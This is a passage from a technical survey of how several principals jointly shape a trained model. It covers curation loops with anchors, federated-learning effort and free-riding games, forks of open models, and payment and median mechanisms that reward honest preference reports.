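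The paper also reports results from running the large-pool formula directly for different values of q. The typical difference between q and the final share was about 13 percentage points when the peaks were 1 apart, and less than 1 point when they were 2 apart. The paper is less reliable on how fast other outputs disappear, because its text describes much faster decay at larger distances while its table shows almost the same rate at every distance.

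A harder test used the same image-generation setup as Ferbach and colleagues, a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which is a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. Each preference favoured one class, as judged by a separate classifier, and the loop ran for 25 rounds. The table converts the paper's measure of class diversity into the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. The last column shows FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better.

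| Preferences | Equivalent number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 30–70 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40–60 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split 50–50 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More preferences clearly helped, but a principal with 30% of the selections had almost no effect on the variety of classes. A 30–70 mixture would have scored 1.8. In the large-pool theory, a principal with 30% loses its favourite only if it values that favourite less than about 2.3 times as much as the other principal's favourite. Either leakage was high or the theory's assumptions failed, possibly because the pools were small. The paper's separate test of pool size found little difference above 256 candidates, but its smallest pool had 16.

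The same generator gave similar results when the preferences came from three neural networks trained to judge image quality. FID was 60 to 72 with one network, 52 to 58 with two and about 44 with three. A small GPT-2 model, trained for 20 rounds with two preferred answer lengths, kept a wider spread of answer lengths when those two lengths were further apart.

The test closest to ordinary language-model training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses and trained on a selection of them. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Alternating equally between the two kept both scores competitive. With alternation, about 60% of two-word sequences in the model's output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under either reward alone. This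 shows that alternation can slow the loss of variety in a real language model, but not that the model had reached the predicted mixture. The test also didn't involve organisations choosing the rewards.

### When raters' differences average out

Alternation preserves diversity because one principal judges the whole pool. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) instead studies a loop in which each candidate's score is a common reward plus its own random adjustment, which represents differences between raters. When the pool is large, these adjustments average out, and retraining multiplies an output's probability by Q(x) divided by the model's average Q, where Q(x) is the average of e to the power of x's score.

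Suppose A scores each candidate with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, independently of who scores the others. Without medium answers, Q is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 for short answers and 1.8 for long ones. The ratio of short to long answers grows by 22% each round, so long answers eventually disappear, whereas alternation would leave them at 30%. The same two principals, with the same preferences and overall influence, get a different model depending on whether one of them judges a whole pool or they divide up the candidates.

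Zhao and colleagues prove that without an anchor the model concentrates on the outputs with the highest Q. This generalises Ferbach and colleagues' result, in which all raters share one reward. They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in rewards can move the limit to a completely different set of outputs if some outputs are close enough to the best. The table shows this effect in the example when A's influence is close to half. The anchored version takes 10% of each round's training data from a fixed set with equal numbers of short and long answers.

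| Large-pool procedure | Short answers if A has 51% | Short answers if A has 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating principals, no anchor | 52% | 48% |
| Averaging within comparisons, no anchor | 100% | 0% |
| Averaging within comparisons, 10% anchor | 54% | 46% |

Alternation handles this particular change well, but it can be just as sensitive when a compromise is close to taking over.

### How much anchoring is enough

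Write α for the anchor's share of the training data. Zhao and colleagues prove that with pools of K candidates, the model converges to a single limit from any start if

α > 1 − 1/K

If two models differ in a small share d of their outputs, one can match up their pools so that the pools differ with probability at most Kd. Identical pools lead to identical selections, so the selected data also differs by at most Kd. The anchor lowers this bound to (1 − α)Kd, which is less than d when the condition holds. This is true for each principal's selections separately, so the argument also applies when the principals alternate.

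The anchor must make up more than 50% of each round's data for pairs and more than 75% for pools of four. An anchor this strong also limits the effect of errors in the rewards. With pools of four and an 80% anchor, changing every reward by at most 0.1 moves at most 10% of the model's output, however long the retraining continues. But the principals then influence only a fifth of each round's data.

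An anchor share below the finite-pool threshold may well be enough. For infinitely large pools, Zhao and colleagues require only a share above zero, provided that the initial model and reference data include the outputs with the highest Q and some technical conditions hold. For finite pools, their threshold approaches 100% as the pool grows, and they leave open what happens below it. Ferbach and colleagues had studied the loop under an equivalent condition without proving that it converges.

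The logarithmic potential leads to the same conclusion for alternation with large pools. An anchor has the same effect as extra principals who each want one particular output and give no value to any other. The update is still Cover's, but it now increases (1 − α)Φ plus α times the average of log p(x) over the reference data. If the list of outputs is finite and all of them appear in the reference data, this function has a single maximum, and no output's probability can fall to zero because its logarithm would fall without limit. If 10% of the data is an equal mix of short, medium and long answers, the example with medium answers worth 2.5 settles at 19% short, 70% medium and 11% long.

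## Partners who choose how much training effort to contribute

Partners that agree on how a model should behave can still disagree about who does the work of training it. This can happen in *federated learning*, where several partners train one model without pooling their raw data. In each round, a server sends every partner the current weights. Each partner trains them on its own data and returns only the new weights. The server averages these weights, usually counting those from partners with more data more heavily, and the next round starts from that average.

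These partners decide only how much to contribute, whereas the data providers pulled a model toward different targets. *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wang and Zuazua, 2026) shows that this decision can also be a potential game, and that a tiny change in the reward can move the whole group from almost no effort to a great deal.

### A reward that rises with everyone's effort

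Each partner i chooses an effort s_i, the number of passes it makes through its own data in each round, between a minimum and a maximum. The server pays for every unit of effort at a price equal to a *reward factor* λ times the partners' average effort. If m partners have equal amounts of data, partner i's payoff is

(λ/m) × s_i × (s_1 + … + s_m) − α_i s_i²

where α_i measures how costly effort is for that partner. The cost is quadratic because each extra pass is more of a burden than the last. The quality of the finished model does not appear in the payoff, so partners in this game work only for the reward.

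When one partner raises its effort by a unit, every other partner's incentive to work rises by λ/m. The effect is the same for every pair, so the game passes the cross-derivative test. The potential is

P = (λ/2m)(s_1 + … + s_m)² + (λ/2m − α_1)s_1² + … + (λ/2m − α_m)s_m²

With unequal amounts of data, a larger partner affects the average more than a smaller one does, but a weighted potential still exists.

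Liu and colleagues illustrate the game with two partners who have α = 1 and can choose any effort from 1 to 5. Each partner's best response is the other's effort multiplied by λ/(4 − 2λ), restricted to the range from 1 to 5.

| Reward factor λ | Best response, as a multiple of the other's effort | Equilibrium efforts | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.93 | both 1 | 0.3 |
| 4/3 | 1 | any equal efforts from 1 to 5 | 0.33 to 8.33 |
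| 1.4 | 1.17 | both 5 | 10 |

When the reward factor λ is 1.3, each partner wants to contribute slightly less effort than the other. If both start at 5 and take turns adjusting, they reach the minimum after 23 turns. When λ is 1.4, each wants to contribute slightly more than the other, and if both start at 1, they reach the maximum after 12 turns. Raising the reward factor by 8% therefore increases their final effort fivefold.

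At the critical value of 4/3, each partner wants to match the other's effort exactly. If their efforts are 2 and 4, the first to move adopts the other's level and both stay there, so the order of moves determines whether both contribute 2 or 4. The potential is 0 at all of these equilibria, although the highest equilibrium payoffs are 25 times the lowest.

At λ = 1.3, each partner would get 7.5 instead of 0.3 if both contributed maximum effort, but each could then gain a little by contributing less than the other.

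For larger groups, the critical value is the λ that solves

λ/(2mα_1 − λ) + … + λ/(2mα_m − λ) = 1

At an equilibrium, each partner whose effort is not at a limit contributes a fixed multiple of the group's average effort. At the critical value, these multiples average 1. If all partners have the same cost α, the critical value is 2mα/(m + 1), which is close to 2α for a large group.

### How reliably the group settles

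Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique at every λ except the critical value. They also prove that partners who take turns giving best responses converge to it if λ is below m times the smallest α. But convergence can be slow near the critical value. In the two-partner example with λ = 1.34, moving from minimum to maximum effort takes more than 100 turns.

The proof of uniqueness assumes that each partner keeps the same effort in every round. If partners can vary their effort, a potential function still exists, but there can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose two partners with α = 1 must each make 10 passes in total over two rounds, and λ is 1.5. It is an equilibrium for both partners to make all their passes in the same round, whether the first or the second, and this gives each partner a payoff of 50. Making five passes each in both rounds is also an equilibrium, but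 it gives each partner only 25.

The even split is also fragile. If one partner moves a single pass from the second round to the first, the other's best response is to move 1.5 passes, and they keep responding to each other until all the work is in the first round. After a slight change in the opposite direction, they would end up with all of it in the second.

The sudden jump depends on the server's pricing rule. If the server instead paid a fixed price p per unit of effort, each partner would choose an effort of p/(2α_i), within its limits, whatever the others did. Effort would then change smoothly with the price. Liu and colleagues expect similar thresholds under other cost functions if rewards still rise with group effort, but they prove the result only for quadratic costs and constant effort.

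### What the jump does to a trained model

To see how much the jump matters for training, Liu and colleagues calculated the equilibrium efforts of simulated partners at four reward factors, then trained models with those efforts for 200 rounds. The costs α ranged from 1 to 2. The minimum effort was one pass, and the maximum was 20 to 30 passes.

The table shows results for 1,000 partners with equal amounts of data. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of the CIFAR-10 picture set, and IMDB is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

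| Reward factor λ | Average effort | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 1.00 | 43.4% | 12.0% | 53.5% |
| 2.90 | 1.32 | 47.7% | 14.2% | 52.3% |
| 2.91 | 16.41 | 55.8% | 20.8% | 79.6% |
| 4.69 | 25.05 | 56.1% | 21.2% | 81.9% |

The film-review model's accuracy rose from little better than guessing to nearly 80% when λ rose from 2.90 to 2.91. A test with 3,000 partners and unequal amounts of data gave an even larger jump. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 66.5% when λ rose from 2.88 to 2.89.

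Liu and colleagues suggest that a server should set λ slightly above the critical value, since higher rewards add little accuracy, but they don't account for how much the server pays. With equal amounts of data, the total reward per partner is λ times the square of the average effort, and raising λ from 2.90 to 2.91 multiplies the server's bill by about 155. A small error in estimating the partners' costs could produce either an undertrained model or a very large bill.

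The experiments show that the predicted difference in effort is large enough to matter for accuracy. They do not test whether real organisations would choose those levels of effort, because the researchers set each simulated partner's effort to the calculated value.

### When partners want the model itself

Free-riding becomes a problem when organisations value the common model and pay for their own training. In *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) analysed an early version of this game, in which each organisation chooses how much of its data to train on. More data from any organisation makes the model more accurate for everyone, but each organisation pays for its own computing. The paper's examples include MELLODDY, a drug-research project with 17 partners.

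Each organisation then has a preferred total amount of data, which is higher if it values accuracy more or has cheaper computing. It contributes only enough to bring the group up to that total. Suppose four organisations have 10 units of data each and prefer totals of 25, 15, 12 and 8. The first uses all 10 of its units. The second adds 5 to bring the total to 15, and the other two add nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that equilibria always have this form, with at most one organisation using only part of its data.

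This game also has a weighted potential. Write v_i for the value organisation i puts on accuracy, e_i for its cost per unit of data and x_i for the amount it uses. If we divide each organisation's total cost by v_i, the accuracy term becomes the same for everyone. Every move that lowers an organisation's cost therefore also lowers

accuracy loss + (e_1/v_1)x_1 + … + (e_m/v_m)x_m

This function counts the accuracy loss only once, although every organisation suffers from it. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the part of the accuracy loss that depends on data is inversely proportional to the square root of the total amount of data. Eight identical organisations would therefore do best with four times as much data as they use at equilibrium, assuming they have that much.

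The two effort games have opposite incentives. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, a partner works harder when the others do, so the partners' efforts tend to rise and fall together. If partners instead want the model itself, each does less when the others do more.

Repeated training can reduce free-riding. If banks retrain a model every month, for example, one that contributes too little this month can be punished later. Zhang and colleagues construct an arrangement in which some free riders start contributing, every organisation does better than at the one-round equilibrium, and the threat of punishment deters them all from deviating. In their simulations, this reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data used by up to 82.3%.

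The arrangement works only if the organisations care enough about the future and the server can verify what each one contributes. Repeating the one-round equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### When each partner keeps its own model

In *Multiplayer Federated Learning* (Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou, 2025), each player trains its own model rather than sharing one, and its loss also depends on the other players' models. A server collects the latest versions and sends them all to every player. The players train for several steps between exchanges, treating the other models as fixed.

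Their convergence theorem does not require a potential. It first assumes that each player's loss is convex and smooth in that player's own model, meaning that it has no separate valleys and its slope changes at a limited rate. The other two assumptions concern F(x), the list of all the players' gradients when their models are at x. For some equilibrium x* and positive numbers μ and ℓ, every x must satisfy

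F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ μ|x − x*|²

F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ |F(x)|²/ℓ

The first condition, *quasi-strong monotonicity*, means that players get closer to the equilibrium if they all take a small enough gradient step together. The second, *star-cocoercivity*, limits the size of the gradients, so steps of a known size do not overshoot.

The adapters with an anchor of strength c, which had no exact potential, satisfy both conditions with μ = c and ℓ = (1 + c²)/c. Without the anchor, no positive μ satisfies them. If the adapters exchange settings after every step, the theorem allows steps of up to 1/ℓ, or about 0.099 for c = 0.1, which is half the exact limit calculated earlier.

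Conversely, the two-partner effort game with λ = 1.4 has a potential but is not quasi-strongly monotone, because small increases in effort lead to larger ones until the partners reach their limits. A potential and quasi-strong monotonicity are therefore two separate ways to show that play settles.

Training for longer between exchanges can undo the guarantee. Yoon and colleagues call this problem *player drift*, and one of their examples has the same form as the anchored adapter game. With c = 0.1, if both organisations train to their optimum between exchanges, their distance from the equilibrium grows tenfold with each exchange. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the step size to shrink roughly in proportion as the number of steps between exchanges grows. Yoon and colleagues tested the method on simple quadratic games and simulated robots, so how well it would work for language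 models is unknown.

### When a specialist contributes, free-rides or abstains

The bargaining game in *Fine-Tuning Games* adds the option of not taking part. The developer and the specialist businesses first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and each specialist decides whether to improve the model for its own field.

Suppose the developer has brought the model to a performance of 20, revenue equals performance, and a specialist keeps 20% of the revenue from its field. The specialist earns 4 without improving anything, and its first unit of improvement would earn it another 0.2.

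| Cost of offering the model unimproved | Cost of the first unit of improvement | Specialist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | contributes |
| 1 | 0.5 | free-rides |
| 6 | 0.5 | abstains |
| 6 | 0.1 | contributes or abstains |

The paper proves that these two comparisons determine the choice in every case except the last, provided the specialist's payoff has a single peak as its investment rises. In the last case, offering the unimproved model loses 2, so the specialist contributes only if further improvements can earn back more than that.

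A free-riding specialist is less of a problem here than in the data-sharing game, because the developer still receives 80% of the revenue. The developer may still want to offer the specialist a larger share to encourage it to invest. If both sides have quadratic costs and the specialist's costs are half the developer's, even a developer who could dictate the terms would give the specialist a third of the revenue.

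In the model's default setup, both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. This assumption is reasonable if the developer can refuse access, but much less reasonable if the specialist already has the weights.

### When a partner can leave with a copy

In the first row of the table, the specialist earns 3 if it offers the shared model unimproved, but it would earn 19 if it could take a copy and keep all the revenue. To keep the specialist, the developer would have to give up nearly all its revenue from that field or provide something the copy lacks, such as regular updates. A developer that expected specialists to leave would need another reason to build the model.

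Partners in ordinary federated learning can leave easily, because the server sends them the full model every round. A partner that leaves keeps the current weights but loses the benefit of everyone else's later training.

Partners' ability to leave also limits how far a shared model can be from any partner's target. Suppose two partners want the model at 0 and 1, and each loses the squared distance from its target if it stays, or 0.36 if it leaves to maintain a separate copy. Each stays only if the model is within 0.6 of its target, so the shared model must be between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep both. If the loss from leaving is below 0.25, no shared model keeps both. A potential calculated for a fixed group of partners may therefore predict an outcome that would make a partner leave.

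Separate copies of a model are common when its weights are freely available. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It used developers' records of which model each new one came from to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants. Merges, which combine two or more models into one, were much rarer than other kinds of adaptation, so separate branches seldom rejoined.

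Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that many developers make similar changes. Licences changed in about 15% of the 320,065 recorded steps from parent to child, mostly from restrictive terms to more permissive ones. A single ranking of the 20 most common licences matched the main direction of change in 132 of 140 pairs of licences, so licences mostly moved in one direction and rarely cycled.

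Laufer and colleagues measured how similar models were by comparing their descriptions, such as licence, language and task, rather than their behaviour. Some of the similarity may come from software that fills in those descriptions automatically. Many of the developers were never partners in the original model and may have had no complaint about it. The trees therefore show that developers routinely copy and branch models, but not how often they do so because of a disagreement.

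The organisation that adapts a model can also reach more users than the one that built it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes new intermediaries that compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

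Developers can also switch to a different model family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked which families developers chose for new fine-tuned and adapted models on Hugging Face. Meta's Llama fell from a peak share of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

This shift resembles the jump in the effort game, but it may have a different cause. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose the best open model. Developers who each chose this way independently could switch to the same model together, even without any reward for matching one another.

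## A provider that charges principals for their influence

Principals exaggerate when influence is free, as the data providers did. A provider that controls the training can discourage this by charging for influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out how much each principal should pay. The intended setting is a service that trains one model for several groups with similar values but different priorities, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals.

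Each principal reports a reward model, which scores every possible answer, and a size, the number of people it represents. The provider then trains the model that maximises

S = w_1v_1 + … + w_nv_n − D

where v_i is principal i's average reward from the model's answers, w_i is its size, and D is the penalty from an anchor at the starting model. Rewards cannot be negative, and in one version of the setup each principal's favourite answer must score exactly 1. Principals therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all their rewards, but they can still misreport in other ways.

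### How a principal gains when influence is free

Suppose hospitals A and B, each of size 1, share a model that initially gives detailed and short answers equally often. D is 0.5 times the KL divergence from this initial model. A assigns a reward of 1 to detailed answers and 0.5 to short ones. B assigns 0 to detailed answers and 1 to short ones.

If both hospitals are honest, short answers have a total reward of 1.5 and detailed ones 1, so the trained model gives short answers 73% of the time. A's average reward is 0.63. If A instead claims that short answers are worth nothing to it, the totals are equal and training leaves the model giving short answers 50% of the time. A's true average reward rises to 0.75, while B's falls from 0.73 to 0.5.

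Sun and colleagues prove that a principal that sees some value in every answer, but prefers some to others, always gains by understating its reward for the answer it likes least, whatever the others report. B can't do this because its lowest reward is already 0. With more than two answers, though, B could usually gain by misreporting its reward for one in the middle. When D is a KL penalty, their condition for such a gain is simple: a principal gains by slightly overstating its reward for a middle answer that it likes more than the model's average answer, or slightly understating its reward for one that it likes less.

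### The payment rule

Write S_−i for S without principal i's own term. It still includes the anchor. Principal i pays

S_−i(model trained without i) − S_−i(model trained with i)

This payment is the loss that i's report imposes on everyone else. In the example, a model trained without A would give short answers 88% of the time, and S_−A would be 0.717. With A's honest report, S_−A is 0.676, so A pays 0.041. The rule adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and similar problems.

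Principal i's payoff is its reward from the model minus its payment:

w_iv_i + S_−i(model trained with i) − S_−i(model trained without i)

The first two terms add up to S for the model that the provider trains. The last term doesn't depend on i's report. So i's payoff is highest when the provider maximises S with i's true rewards in it, which the provider does if i reports them.

The table shows what happens when A changes its report on short answers and B stays honest. Total welfare is S calculated from both hospitals' true rewards.

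| A's reported reward for short answers | Short answers | A's average reward | A's payment | A's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.560 | 0 | 0.560 | 1.276 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 73% | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.593 | 1.310 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.579 | 1.296 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 | 1.250 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns always differ by 0.717, so A's payoff and total welfare rise and fall together. In the first row, A reports that it likes both kinds of answer equally, so it has no effect on the model and pays nothing. An honest principal never does worse than in that case, so it has no reason to stay silent and use the others' model for free. The same rule removes the incentive to overstate size.

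In the data providers' contest, suppose n providers with equal influence have squared losses, and the developer averages their reports. Without charges, the potential rises as the reports move apart. With these charges, the game has a different exact potential, −1/n times the sum of the squared misreports, which is highest when everyone is honest. With a KL penalty, there is generally no exact potential, because the effect of one principal's report on the model depends on the others' reports. With or without an exact potential, honesty is a best response to anything the others do, so principals can reach the honest equilibrium in one step, even if they all move at once.

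Payments that encourage honesty can leave the principals worse off. With targets of −0.1 and 0.3, honesty lowers the two principals' combined squared loss from 0.10 in the free contest to 0.08. But each principal pays 0.04, so together they pay 0.08, four times the 0.02 they gain from the better model. Sun and colleagues treat the payments as a way to share the cost of training, which the principals would have to cover anyway.

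With a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal must equal this one plus an amount that doesn't depend on the principal's own report. If the provider must also never pay a principal, it can't charge less than this rule does.

The rule works only if the provider maximises the sum of the principals' rewards, not the reward of the worst-off principal or the product of the rewards. For those other objectives, another loop test determines whether any payments can make it optimal for principals to report truthfully. The test takes a circle of reward models that a principal might truly have. For each model, it calculates how much more reward a principal with those preferences gets by reporting that model than by reporting the previous one in the circle. Suitable payments exist if and only if these gains add up to at least zero around every circle.

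### Noisy rewards and extra training runs

A provider will never know the reward models exactly. Sun and colleagues prove that if every reward the provider uses is within ε of the reported one, a principal can gain at most 2w_iε by misreporting its rewards. A hospital with 100 users and errors of up to 0.01 could gain at most 2, compared with a maximum possible value of 100. The proof assumes that the provider finds the best model for the noisy rewards, so it doesn't cover a training run that ends at a different model.

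Many principals can compare answers but could not supply a reward model. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate VCG payments from such comparisons. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per participant, so halving the gain takes about four times as many comparisons. They studied allocating resources such as electricity, and assumed that each participant's costs are a weighted sum of known features. Extending their method to language models would require a similarly simple description of what principals like.

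Calculating the payments also takes a lot of compute, because with n principals the provider needs n extra training runs, each leaving one principal out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can choose the comparison model from versions saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra compute but weakens the guarantee, because principal i's report influenced those versions. Or it can train without i and stop early. This preserves the guarantee, but the provider may owe i money if the early-stopped model is worse for the others than the final one.

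### Tests with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the rule with Llama-2-7B on two tasks. In the first, the model was a chat assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness while the other cared about humour. In the second, the model summarised Reddit posts, and one group cared about quality while the other cared about faithfulness. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Either kind of misreporting could get the group a model it liked better, but once payments were included, honest reporting gave it the highest payoff in every case tested.

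Another simulation used published scores for models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Three groups, of sizes 3, 2 and 1, each cared about one of these qualities. The table shows the results when the first group misreported its size.

| Reported size, relative to true size | Group's value from the model | Payoff after payment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.51 |
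| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

The penalty for lying can be much larger. When three groups had sizes of 4, 5 and 3, the first group raised its value from 1.05 to 4.00 by tripling its reported size, but its payoff fell from 0.43 to −2.51.

In the Llama-2 tests, the researchers trained one model for each reward, blended the weights in different proportions, and let the provider pick the best blend, instead of training a new model for every report. The theorem guarantees that principals do best by reporting honestly when the provider picks the best model from a fixed list, so the experiments are more informative about how much principals gain from lying when influence is free. They don't show whether real organisations would understand the rule well enough to be honest.

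### When this round's model starts the next round

The guarantee covers a single round. If each round starts from the previous round's model, a principal may accept a loss now to get a better starting point later.

Suppose the two hospitals train twice, the second run starts from the first run's model, and the provider bills each run separately. B reports honestly in both runs, and A reports honestly in the second because there is no later run to influence. If A reports 0.25 instead of 0.5 for short answers in the first run, its payoff falls by 0.014 in that run but rises by 0.022 in the second, which starts from a model that gives fewer short answers, as A prefers. The lie also lowers the best value of S_−A that the provider could achieve in the second run by 0.065, and neither bill includes this harm.

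Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, solve this problem by also charging for future harm. In each round, a participant pays for the harm it causes the others in that round plus the discounted reduction in what they could achieve in all later rounds. Reporting honestly is then a best response after any history, as long as the others are honest too. Their proof assumes that all participants discount the future at the same rate and that what each learns privately is independent of what the others learn.

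The provider must also plan ahead, because the proof holds only if the provider chooses what is best over all rounds. Suppose it adds the future harm to A's first bill but still trains each model only for that run's S. A would then gain 0.02 by pretending to like short answers as much as detailed ones. This works because a larger move in the first run raises total welfare over the two runs, and A's payoff now rises with that total.

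Planning ahead requires a good forecast of how one round of training affects the next. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) reports that this kind of mechanism is truthful when everyone's choices lead to later states by a known rule, and studies what to do when the rule is unknown. For language models, the rule is mostly unknown. For example, Sweeney's forecasts of the effects of training order lost much of their accuracy within fifty steps.

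Ma and Kumar (2018), in *The Strategic LQG System*, set a stricter requirement, that honesty be optimal even if the others lie. If nothing unpredictable happens, the provider can collect all the reports at the start, fix the whole sequence of choices and charge one lump sum, which reduces the problem to a single round with a longer list of choices. If participants keep receiving new private information, Ma and Kumar think that no general mechanism meeting this requirement is feasible. They construct one for linear systems with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed noise, provided that the provider already knows how each system works.

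Repetition also makes collusion easier. The two data providers with targets of −0.1 and 0.3 could agree to both report 0.1. They would get the same output as with honest reports and pay nothing. In a single round, either could gain 0.02 by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, but if they meet every month, the threat of losing future savings may keep them from breaking it. *Repeated Nash Implementation* notes that when there is no final round and participants are patient, an organiser can achieve only outcomes that are efficient for the participants themselves, which does not take into account the revenue of the provider that charges them.

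### Honesty without money

For a single dimension of behaviour, a provider can get honest reports without charging principals by setting the model's output to the median reported target. With targets of −0.1, 0 and 0.3, the median is 0. It stays at 0 if the principal at 0.3 reports 1 or the principal at −0.1 reports −1. Either could move the median only by reporting a number on the other side of 0, which would move the output further from its target.

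The median ignores how far away the other principals are. If the third target were 1 instead of 0.3, the output would still be 0 and the squared losses would add up to 1.01, compared with 0.74 if the output were the average target. Honesty also depends on principals caring about the output. In the model that Hao and Duan studied in 2024, labelers want influence for its own sake. Under a median rule, they therefore try to guess which report will be the median, and may all settle on a number that nobody believes.

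Taking the median of each dimension separately can fail when there are several dimensions. Suppose a model can give an accurate answer or a warm one, but not an answer that is both. Three principals report how much they value each quality.

| Principal | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The provider chooses the warm answer because warmth has the higher median, and A gets 0.2. If A claims not to value warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0, the provider chooses the accurate answer, and A gets 1. A can change the outcome by lowering the median for warmth, even though it cannot raise the median for accuracy.

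Kleine Buening and colleagues show that strategyproof training with k labelers can be k times worse than the best policy. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a general limit on voting rules. In the form they use, the theorem implies that any rule under which honesty is always optimal either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Payments avoid this limit, since under Sun and colleagues' rule the provider trains the model that maximises S.

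Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result without payments by restricting the problem and accepting approximate honesty. They assume the provider can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently, which would rule out the conflict between accuracy and warmth. Their method estimates each labeler's reward weights, allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, and takes the median across labelers for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case score.

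With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). It also depends on whether that labeler's comparisons cover the full range of policies the provider might choose, because a lie could lead to any of them. The loss in average welfare with k labelers is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term again depends on how well the data covers the relevant behaviour. The first term is the loss from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks only as the number of labelers grows. The method therefore suits a large pool of labelers much better than three organisations. Even with a large pool, it works well only if the median is close to the average. If 60% of people slightly dislike warnings and 40% badly need them, a median rule removes the warnings however many people take part.

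The scheme that Hao and Duan proposed in 2024 penalizes labelers differently, by cutting their weights according to their squared errors. A labeler who believes that an answer is better with probability 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it expects to lose less weight by reporting honestly. Over T rounds, the combined forecast's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate labeler by at most an amount proportional to √T. With a plain average or a median, the excess can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average excess per round never disappears.

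These results measure accuracy rather than welfare, and they require someone to eventually learn the right answer. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), for example, drivers report whether a road is congested, and sensors in the pavement later show who was right. There is no comparable way to check whether a chatbot should refuse to give investment advice.

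### Principals who cannot be asked to pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to complicated billing. For regulators and the public, a more serious problem is that the rule charges most to the principals whose wishes most harm the others. In the first example, hospital B pays 0.231 and A only 0.041, because B's report does more to move the model away from what the other hospital wants. A regulator that insists on warnings that every company dislikes would be charged for all the losses those warnings cause the companies, even though imposing such losses is part of its job.

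The rule also assumes that every principal can pay and values a unit of reward at the same amount of money. A clinic that can't afford the 0.231 charge would have to report a weaker preference than it has, and the model would move toward the richer hospital's preference. This matters less between departments of one company, where head office can give each department a budget for these charges.

If the regulator is exempt from payment, the other principals still report honestly, since honesty is optimal for them whatever anyone else reports. But the regulator can then exaggerate for free. Suppose a regulator with a target of −0.1 pays nothing and a bank with a target of 0.3 pays by the rule. If the regulator reports −0.5 and the bank honestly reports 0.3, the average is −0.1, the regulator's target. The bank pays 0.16 instead of the 0.04 it would pay if the regulator were honest, because it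 is charged for the harm that the regulator falsely claims to suffer.

A better approach is to treat the regulator's demand as a legal limit on which models the provider may train. The provider then chooses the best permitted model and calculates the other principals' payments using permitted models only. Those principals' incentives stay the same as long as their reports can't change the limit. The payment rule wouldn't stop the regulator from setting a stricter limit than it needs, so courts or elected politicians would have to do that.
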